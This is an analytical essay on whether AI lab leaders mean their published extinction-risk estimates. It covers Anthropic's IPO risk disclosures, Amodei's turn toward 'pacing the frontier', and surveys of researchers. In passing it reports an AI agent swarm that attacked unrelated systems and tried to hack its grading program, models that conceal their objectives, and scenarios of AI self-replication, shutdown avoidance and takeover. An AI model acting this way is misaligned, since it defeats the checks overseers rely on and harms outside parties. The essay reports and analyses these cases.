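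Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company called Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe made a similar accusation in a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They had talked about pauses with investors, politicians and AI safety researchers. They wrote that too many of these people were lying by publicly backing milder policies to keep their influence while privately thinking that work on artificial general intelligence should stop.

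In reply to the accusation of lying, one commenter said that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. Another suggested that many people don't call for a halt because they don't want one. Both are decent replies, but they also show that it is hard to infer a person's estimate from the policy they support. People who privately put the risk at 30% and at 3% could campaign for the same modest law.

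A third commenter gave a more specific example, from a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to the effect on jobs, and Altman's reply was about jobs. Marcus, who was also testifying, told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that he had never said what it was. Asked again, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world".

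The commenter considers this a lie of omission. But if Altman was hiding his fear from the senators, he did so only briefly. Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which was certainly stronger than his answer to them.

Altman's more recent statement that the odds are "very low" looks like an attempt to reassure people, particularly since OpenAI is preparing to sell shares. But it doesn't contradict what he said before. AI could be the greatest threat to humanity's existence and still be unlikely to end it, if every other threat is even less likely to do so. By refusing to give a number, Altman has made it almost impossible to tell whether his estimate changes between audiences or over time.

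### Why quitting says more than warning, and staying says little

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI researcher really believes the risk is high. The table shows how the researcher's actions should change that estimate. The first two columns of percentages are invented, and the third is calculated from them.

| What the researcher does | Believers who would do this | Non-believers who would do this | Chance that the researcher believes it |
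|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the public | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Quits at great personal cost | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| Stays in the job | 80% | 98% | 45% |

The last column is the share of believers among everyone who would take the same action. For a warning, that is 90/(90 + 60), or 60%. A warning is weak evidence of belief because it requires little sacrifice, and many people who don't believe it would give it anyway, for attention or to fit in with their colleagues. Hardly any non-believers would quit, so quitting is strong evidence.

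Staying at an AI lab is only weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in the danger, because most people there who do believe in it stay too. They may think the risk is lower with their lab involved than without it, or they may need the salary. Staying would prove insincerity only if everyone who believed in the danger would quit. So a critic can't conclude from a lab's data centres alone that its leaders don't mean what they say.

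Coxon made the clearest financial sacrifice of anyone in this debate, giving up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Axios didn't report what the shares would have been worth, but Nolan reported that Anthropic was approaching a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion.

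Coxon's remaining shares in OpenAI give him a possible motive to damage Anthropic, its rival. But he was at least as hard on OpenAI, and the temporary ban on improving models that he suggested would presumably reduce the value of those shares. The State of AI, a publication about the industry, considered whether the resignation was staged to promote Anthropic before its listing. It granted that talk of doom has been good for the company but thought the details counted against the theory. One problem is that American law restricts promotional statements by companies preparing to sell shares, so a staged resignation could have delayed the sale it was supposed to help.

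Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believes the danger is serious, but it doesn't show what probability he assigns to it. He said on the BBC that failing to slow AI soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). One listener could take "a strong chance" to mean 15% and another 60%.

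Anthropic as a company has also made choices that hurt its business, but most are weak evidence of what it believes about extinction. In early 2026 it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. The refusal shows that Anthropic will lose customers over a principle, but someone who put the risk of extinction at zero could hold the same principle. Its decision in 2022 not to release a chatbot before ChatGPT is more relevant, because safety was the stated reason. Futurism calls that story a cornerstone of Anthropic's mythology. The company still gave up an advantage, although nobody could have known then how large it would be.

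### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus (S-1), published on 26 October 2026, offers an unusual chance to compare what a frontier lab tells the public with what it tells investors, who can sue if a company hides a serious risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had presented a satirical version in September, in which management considers the collapse of civilisation acceptable in pursuit of its noble mission. The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger in terms of regulation, reputation and liability rather than use Hubinger's terms.

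Anthropic's IPO filing has about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In the most discussed passage, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic writes that concerns have been "raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The passage doesn't identify who inside Anthropic is concerned or give a probability.

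| Audience | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| A conference, September 2025 | Amodei | "25% chance that things go really, really badly" |
| Readers of his essay, January 2026 | Amodei | The odds are good if people act decisively and carefully |
| Users of X, September 2026 | Hubinger | Over 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Investors, October 2026 | Anthropic | "Concerns have been raised" about existential risks |

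Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as it can. He thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He is right about the tone, since a reader who knew only the prospectus would not guess that the chief executive had put the chance of things going really badly at one in four.

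The State of AI's prediction was also largely correct. Ortutay quotes a warning that a serious incident involving anyone's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, a concern that would matter little if the incident ended humanity. But some of the disclosures go further than legal caution would require. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

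None of this shows that Amodei's 25% was insincere, because companies rarely put probabilities in their risk factors and lawyers edit every sentence. The length of the warnings doesn't show sincerity either. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a danger but seldom for listing too many, so a cautious lawyer would include extinction even if nobody at the company believed it was a risk. The words "within our organization" are slightly better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic could have attributed the concern to outsiders alone.

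Spending is harder to fake than words. Anthropic didn't disclose in its draft prospectus how much it spends on safety research, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Earlier in September it had put safety's share of its research computing at roughly 6%, based on one week in July. The right share depends on how much more safety researchers could achieve with extra chips as well as on the size of the risk, so 6% may not be too low even for a company whose leader has put the risk of catastrophe at 25%. The share would be more informative if Anthropic published it regularly. If its leaders kept saying they were more worried and the share stayed at 6%, investors could reasonably wonder whether that worry was affecting the company's decisions.

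### When 10% is a placeholder

Ten percent is a convenient number to give because it sounds serious without sounding unhinged. A person might also give it without ever having made a calculation. Nolan points out that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that AI researchers typically gave when AI Impacts asked about losing control of AI. The AI models that Kauk surveyed also said 10%.

One way to check whether a figure is a placeholder is to ask the person for the probability of different events over different periods. Suppose they give 10% for extinction by 2036, 10% for extinction by 2100 and 10% for any permanent loss of control. Taken literally, those answers mean that almost all the risk of extinction comes by 2036, and that people would almost never survive a loss of control. More likely, the person is using one number for everything.

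It also helps to ask how good news, such as a treaty, would change a person's estimate. Suppose someone puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 10%, the chance of a treaty at one in four, and the risk with a treaty at 4%. Their estimate without a treaty then has to be 12%, because a quarter of 4 plus three quarters of 12 is 10. Someone who uses their estimate to make decisions should be able to give a figure close to 12% when asked about the risk without a treaty.

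The most direct test is to ask people who give an estimate what they would do differently if it were 1% or 50%. If they would do nothing differently, no decision depended on the number. That can be reasonable, as with Gowers, who is helping an AI safety institute while very unsure how large the risk is.

Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% looks a lot like a placeholder. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) associates the figure with Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, and he was still giving it in October 2026. Keeping the same estimate would be reasonable if he had expected all the progress of those three years, but he had been badly surprised before. He said when he left Google that he used to think general AI was decades away.

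In 2024 Hinton also said that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he gave a lower number because other experts were less worried. Taking account of other people's opinions is sensible, but it makes his published figure partly a report of what his colleagues think. His belief that AI is very dangerous clearly affected what he did, because he left Google to talk about it, but there is no sign that he would have stayed if he had thought the risk was 8%.

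Christiano's estimates look much more like numbers he uses himself. His figures for different events and periods are rough, as he admits, but consistent with each other. Even so, he might well have joined OpenAI's board if his three-year figure had been 5% instead of 15%.

### Amodei, Hubinger and Musk

"I really hate that term," Amodei told Axios when asked for his p(doom), but he gave a number anyway. Someone using the figure as a slogan would be unlikely to start by disowning it, although reluctance can also make a number more convincing. His number has also barely changed, which is more revealing. He implied a range of 10% to 25% on a podcast in 2023 and said 25% in 2025, and Nolan was still quoting the old range in October 2026. By then Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. If he relied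 on a numerical estimate, he would presumably have revised it after reaching that conclusion, but he hasn't published a new one.

In January Amodei thought that substantially slowing AI was untenable, but in September he called on the industry to do it, citing new evidence. So his worry changes with events even if his number doesn't. The worry is probably sincere, and the 25% is probably a rough label for it that he doesn't use when deciding what Anthropic should do.

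Hubinger's "over 10%" has no upper limit, so he can't have used it as a precise input to any decision. But he published it, along with the admission about having no plan, under his own name while his employer was preparing to sell shares. The Next Web stresses that the estimate was personal, not a company forecast. He kept his job, so he risked less than Coxon did, but he had more to lose than most people who repeat a similar figure. That risk and his decade of work on the problem make it very likely that he means what he said about the danger.

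We have more reason to doubt Musk's figures. The 10% he gave on Chinese television in September 2026 was at the bottom of his earlier range, and it was for a risk that sounded milder. He may have become more hopeful, but Tesla's large factory in Shanghai also gave him a reason to sound cheerful. In July 2025, after releasing Grok 4, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. A person who feels that way would build AI whether he put the risk at 10% or 20%, so the number hardly affects what he does.

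### How the public heard the numbers

Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. About a million people saw the post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". This time politicians responded almost immediately. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he described a debate ranging from fears of the end of humanity to talk of marketing hype. He thought governments had to act either way.

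A *Politico* poll the following week found that 63% of Americans feared AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that this figure includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. Anadolu Ajansı's *Anket*, a Turkish report on the poll, adds that 20% called the risk seriously high and 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain. Those 17% are far more pessimistic than Hubinger, whose post helped start the discussion. People who hear a headline figure of 10% evidently don't keep to that estimate themselves.

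Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, takes the poll as a sign that most Americans believe what AI's leaders have been telling them. But Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. If the warnings were meant as advertising, they failed badly. In the *Politico* poll, 48% agreed that AI was already good enough and that developers should suspend work on it to reduce the risks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published two days later, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so support for a halt may depend on how pollsters ask the question.

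The size of the reaction is not evidence that the warnings are true. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was ready for them, because opposition to data centres had grown all year and 77% of people in one survey were worried about electricity prices. He also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim, whether true or false, comes to seem more plausible just because people keep repeating it.

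Voters don't always act on their own stated beliefs about extinction either. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken about three months before Coxon resigned. Of these voters, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely ranked at least two other issues higher. Marketing is an unlikely explanation for their answers. Some may have thought that politicians could do nothing about the risk, and others may have given the pollster an answer they had never thought much about.

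## Evidence that separates the explanations

A worried person who builds AI fits nearly every explanation so far, so finding more such people doesn't help anyone choose between the explanations. It would help to see how a builder acts when the explanations predict different behaviour. One such test would be whether a builder stopped training more powerful models after inspectors confirmed that every other developer in the world, including those in China, had stopped.

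| Why the builder says they keep building | Would they stop if everyone else verifiably had? |
|---|---|
| Someone else would do the same work | Yes |
| Nobody could arrange a global pause | Yes, because somebody has now arranged one |
| Their lab makes its rivals safer | Probably, because no rivals are left to influence |
| Their lab could build superintelligence safely if nobody rushed it | No, this is the chance they were waiting for |
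| A pause would not lower the risk | No |
| The benefits are worth the risk | No |
| They don't believe the number they state | They say yes now and would find a reason to continue later |

The table leaves out people whose estimates are for different catastrophes. Someone who mainly fears terrorists with AI might see little reason to stop AI development, while someone who fears losing control of AI would see a strong reason to.

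Laboratory heads who have addressed a similar question have mostly leaned towards yes. Musk has said for years that he would prefer a pause. Anthropic's June paper on recursive self-improvement said the company would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that they would favour a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Karnofsky warns that not everyone in the industry feels forced to race, which suggests that other builders would say no.

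Agreeing to a hypothetical slowdown doesn't commit anyone to anything, though, and people who support slowing down may still oppose stopping. Those who agreed to stop could also disagree about when to start again. As a first step towards agreeing on when development could continue, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests asking experts in America and China which risks they see and which ways of addressing them look most promising. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority.

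Some builders may not know what they would do. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice. He argues that people don't yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes.

### What lab employees asked for in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter that Marks signed. It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The count later rose to 1,171 on the letter's own site, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and to more than 1,300 by September.

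The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said people might need to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

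Many of the signatories direct the work they want to be able to slow. Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders signed the letter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. A letter from safety researchers alone would have been less surprising, since slowing down would give them more time for their work. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter.

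The signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet. They named no danger sign that should trigger a slowdown, and nobody promised to stop work if other companies stopped. They also gave no probability of catastrophe.

Their reasoning supports the view that competition keeps worried people building. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, came closest to addressing the test in a comment on the letter. He wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", so survival depends on coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

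The letter is weaker evidence about what the other signatories would do. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it because a way to halt AI development is worth having, and so could someone who never expects to use it. Signing was also easy for employees whose chief executive had signed. We would have learned much more, especially from who refused to sign, if the letter had also committed each signatory to support a halt at their own company if the others verifiably halted.

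### How Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

Amodei is the most useful single case, because he changed his position publicly within a year and explained why.

| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Position on slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| January | World Economic Forum | Would favour a slower pace but doubts an international agreement is feasible |
| January | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Stopping or substantially slowing AI is untenable |
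| February | Anthropic's new safety policy | The company drops its commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| July | *Pacing the Frontier* | Signs the request for tools to slow automated AI development |
| 12 September | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | The industry must slow the growth of AI's capabilities |
| 30 November | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Proposes a legal speed limit, but still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable |

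So in January he already liked the idea of a slower pace but thought nobody could bring it about. His fear of dictatorships made a one-sided slowdown look even worse to him. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote that month, in a passage Axios quoted. He ranked AI companies, which control the data centres and can influence millions of users, as the next danger after authoritarian governments.

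In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He noted that in four years AI had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He was complaining that AI was moving so much faster than political institutions, and by September he wanted to slow AI progress.

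Amodei gave two reasons in September for changing his mind. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought this process, if unrestrained, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other reason was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The damage was minimal, but the attack led him to warn about a swarm taking over the internet, which he thought could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He saw the problem as wider than OpenAI, since similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere.

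Both reasons suggest that the danger was closer than Amodei had thought, but neither suggests that a global pause had become easier to arrange or that he had become less willing to take risks. He also believed that today's models, unlike those of 2023, gave researchers a good use for extra time. His belief about whether a slowdown would accomplish something therefore looks like a crux, because his position changed when that belief did.

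His account may be incomplete. Coxon resigned four days before the September essay, and Berkowitz described a surge of anger from the public and Congress. A chief executive preparing to sell shares would have had reason to respond even if he had learned nothing new about AI. But Amodei signed the July letter six weeks before Coxon resigned, so he was probably already moving toward the position he took in the essay.

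Meanwhile his published estimate stayed at 25%, so anyone using it to predict his strategy would have missed the biggest change.

### What Amodei would do alone and what he would do with others

The September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

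Anthropic committed itself to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. But the presence of evaluators doesn't slow AI development, so the company had not promised to slow down alone. Amodei argued that a coordinated approach would gain time without developers losing their commercial advantage or America losing its lead. Someone would propose this if their main reason for not slowing down was fear of losing ground.

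In November he outlined a law based on five principles for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the principles and lists what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The table pairs each principle with the company's closest voluntary step.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins, and disclosure of serious incidents | Regular public risk reports |
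| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block releases and internal training | A pause in general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for outsiders similar to an employee's | Evaluators in place since October |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones | A wait of 14 days |
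| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | A delay of at least six weeks in training its next model |

The fourth row comes closest to measuring how much competition matters to Amodei. He wants everyone to wait four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait on its own. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. The criticism may be fair, but Amodei's insistence on a guarantee is also evidence that competition explains a good part of what Anthropic does.

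Rivalry explains only part of Amodei's position, because 60 to 90 days is far short of a halt. If China and everyone else verifiably stopped, he would no longer need to fear that authoritarian states would build AI first. But he would still expect great benefits from AI and believe that it could be made safe, so he might want to keep building slowly. His answer to the test seems to be that he would accept a much slower pace but probably not a complete stop.

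That is less than Anthropic's June paper suggested when it said the company would expect to pause if others did. The two positions may be compatible, since a company could accept a temporary pause it considered unnecessary if everyone else took part. But campaigners for a pause can't assume that a treaty with China would remove Amodei's objections.

His promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible doesn't depend on what rivals do. Someone who relied only on the argument that others will build it anyway would have no reason to make that promise. The promise fits someone who thinks his lab can make the outcome safer, and who would have nothing to contribute if he were wrong.

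### Rivals who agreed, and a reply from Washington

Altman answered the September essay within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that the subject had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks (Wheatley 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk agreed too. Parekh also lists Hassabis and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as supporters, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a dissenter.

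Altman calls the risk "very low" and Amodei puts it at 25%, yet both agreed that the industry should slow down. This is further evidence that a person's risk estimate is a poor guide to their position, though the agreement did not commit anyone to a particular delay.

Critics saw a commercial motive in Amodei's call for everyone to slow down. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and was preparing to list its shares after two profitable quarters. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

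A leader has the most to gain from a freeze, so self-interest predicts Amodei's call for one quite well. It predicts Musk's support less well, because his company was behind and a freeze would keep it there. But Musk had another interest to consider, because Anthropic, as Berkowitz notes, is a major customer for his data centres.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, gave the most awkward reply. Days earlier, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) had quoted the Treasury's argument that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Sacks instead told the companies to go ahead and slow down, writing that the simplest way for them to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it" (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

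He told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law, which he thought would let them form a cartel. He also rejected an approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people sue a company for harm its products cause. Sacks doesn't share the builders' fears. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that "this is becoming a panic". His quarrel with Amodei is therefore largely about the size of the risk, unlike Amodei's quarrel with Irving.

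Sacks was too quick to dismiss the legal problem. Agreements between competitors to hold back their products are normally suspect under antitrust law, and customers or rivals could sue even if the government did nothing. An approving post by a presidential adviser would not protect the companies in court.

But he was right that any company could slow down by itself. Anthropic showed this eleven weeks later, when it announced its 14-day wait and its training delay without an exemption. Antitrust law can't explain why the company didn't take those steps in September. It may have needed time to plan them, or it may have hoped that others would move first.

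Amodei answered in November that he wanted regulation in addition to liability lawsuits, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. It can do little to prevent the worst outcomes, since nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

### What the companies did next

The leaders' agreement in September led to something smaller than the visible slowdown that should have followed if rivalry were the only obstacle and they trusted each other's public statements.

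Axios reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, but on 28 August it began training a much more powerful one. Two weeks later, Altman promised evaluators in a post but did not mention delaying that run.

Anthropic had scheduled its next pretraining run for November. Amodei did not disclose until 30 November that he had moved it to January at the earliest, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he may delay the run again if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

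Parekh reports that the company also moved technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had already moved, and over 100 more, including several senior leaders, were now following. This may matter more than the delay, because those people would otherwise have kept improving the company's methods while the run was on hold.

Other parts of the announcement restrict less than the headlines suggested. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused general releases of new advanced models. A model that the public can't use can still help with research inside the company, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. The wait covers some of that research but lasts only 14 days. Anthropic's current models also stay on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic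 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so the company keeps its income.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American labs (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. But if the AI Futures Project is right that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic could be sacrificing a fair amount commercially while gaining the world very little time.

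*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on news of the pause, at a time of mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading, less than two weeks after the shares were first listed. A pause that raises the share price is weaker evidence of sincerity than one that lowers it, although Amodei couldn't have been sure beforehand how the market would react.

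Even so, these steps count against the simplest version of the replaceability argument. Someone who believed rivals would immediately take up any work Anthropic dropped would not have dropped any. Amodei seems to think a short delay is worthwhile even if nobody follows, which puts him a little closer to Irving's position than his own remarks about pausing suggest.

Five days after the announcement, it is too early to know whether anyone will follow. If OpenAI or Google also adopts a waiting period, people who expect rivals to ignore a company that slows down should become less confident. If rivals use the six weeks to get ahead, those people will have better evidence for their view than they have now. A small response would be hard to interpret, because companies delay training runs for many reasons.

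### Surveys that ask researchers what they want

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. That makes it harder to dismiss a slowdown as the demand of a few campaigners. But "slowing or stopping" groups Amodei, who wants to slow down, with Häggström, who wants to stop, although they disagree about nearly everything a company should do next.

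The overall figure also doesn't show whether support depends on people's estimates of the risk. Suppose 55% of researchers want to slow or stop, and half of all researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. Overall support would be 55% whether it was 55% in both halves or 90% in the more worried half and 20% in the other, but the estimates would make a difference only in the second case.

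Even under the second pattern, a tenth of the worried researchers would oppose slowing down, and it is their reasoning that needs explaining. Understanding it would require asking them whether they would want their employer to stop if all the others verifiably did. In a smaller survey, Field asked people when they wanted general intelligence built, but not what they would want if everyone else stopped.

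How a question is worded can also change how worried researchers appear. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" The team contrasts the answers with the common picture of researchers fixated on the existential threat from highly advanced systems.

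Those answers are consistent with a survey in which many researchers give extinction a 10% chance. A person could hold that estimate and still name fraud or job losses as their biggest worry, because those are happening now. Asking people for their biggest worry shows what is on their mind, but it is a poor measure of how likely they think a catastrophe is and an even worse one of whether they would stop building AI.

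### Looking for cruxes when the numbers already agree

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week discussion in which eleven worried specialists and eleven sceptics tried to find cruxes systematically. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the results. Participants looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100. For each question, they estimated the chance of a yes, then the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes and if it was no.

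In a simplified version with invented numbers, someone who puts the risk at 20% thinks there is a one-in-four chance that AI systems will be able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. This person would raise their estimate to 32% if the systems can do this by then and lower it to 16% if they can't. These figures are consistent, because a quarter of 32 plus three quarters of 16 is 20. The answer would move the person's estimate by six points on average, so the question is informative for them.

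The researchers measured how much the answer to each question would change people's estimates, and how much it would bring the two sides together. An answer that raised everyone's estimate by five points could do well on the first measure but would leave the two sides as far apart as before.

One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the groups was whether evaluators such as METR would find that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected that learning the answer to one of the top questions would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. The researchers concluded that the two sides disagreed mostly about the longer term and about how the world works more generally, and that no event before 2030 was likely to settle those disagreements. The study can't show how common such disagreements are,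 because it had only 22 participants, who were chosen because they disagreed. They made these forecasts before AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and might answer differently today.

This method would find nothing to explain between Ana and Tom, who both put the risk at 20% while their lab keeps building. The gap between their estimates is already zero. Their disagreement is about the risk if the lab stops, so a study of people like them would have to measure that instead. With invented figures, it might find this:

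| | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if their lab keeps building | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that other labs follow if theirs pauses | 20% | 60% |
| Risk if it pauses and the others follow | 14% | 14% |
| Risk if it pauses and the others don't | 24% | 24% |
| Overall risk if it pauses | 22% | 18% |

Ana and Tom disagree only about whether other labs would follow if theirs paused. Both put the risk of catastrophe after a pause at 14% if the others followed and 24% if they didn't. Ana thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they would follow, which puts the overall risk at 22%, so she wants the lab to continue. Tom thinks the chance is three in five, which puts it at 18%, so he wants the lab to pause. If a lab like theirs paused and the others visibly followed or ignored it, Ana and Tom would have to accept the same figure and would no longer disagree.

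Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Benton, Christiano and Irving would be good people to ask to estimate the risk with and without a particular lab, the chance that rivals would follow a pause, and how much a pause would help if it held. Surveying them would take as much effort as the 2023 study did, and people still employed at a lab might not feel free to answer candidly.

But forecasts can't settle every disagreement. If Ana and Tom filled in the whole table identically, agreed about what AI's benefits would be and still wanted different things, no event before 2030 could show that either was mistaken. They would disagree about how much risk to accept for those benefits, or about whether it's wrong to help build something so dangerous even when refusing wouldn't make anyone safer.
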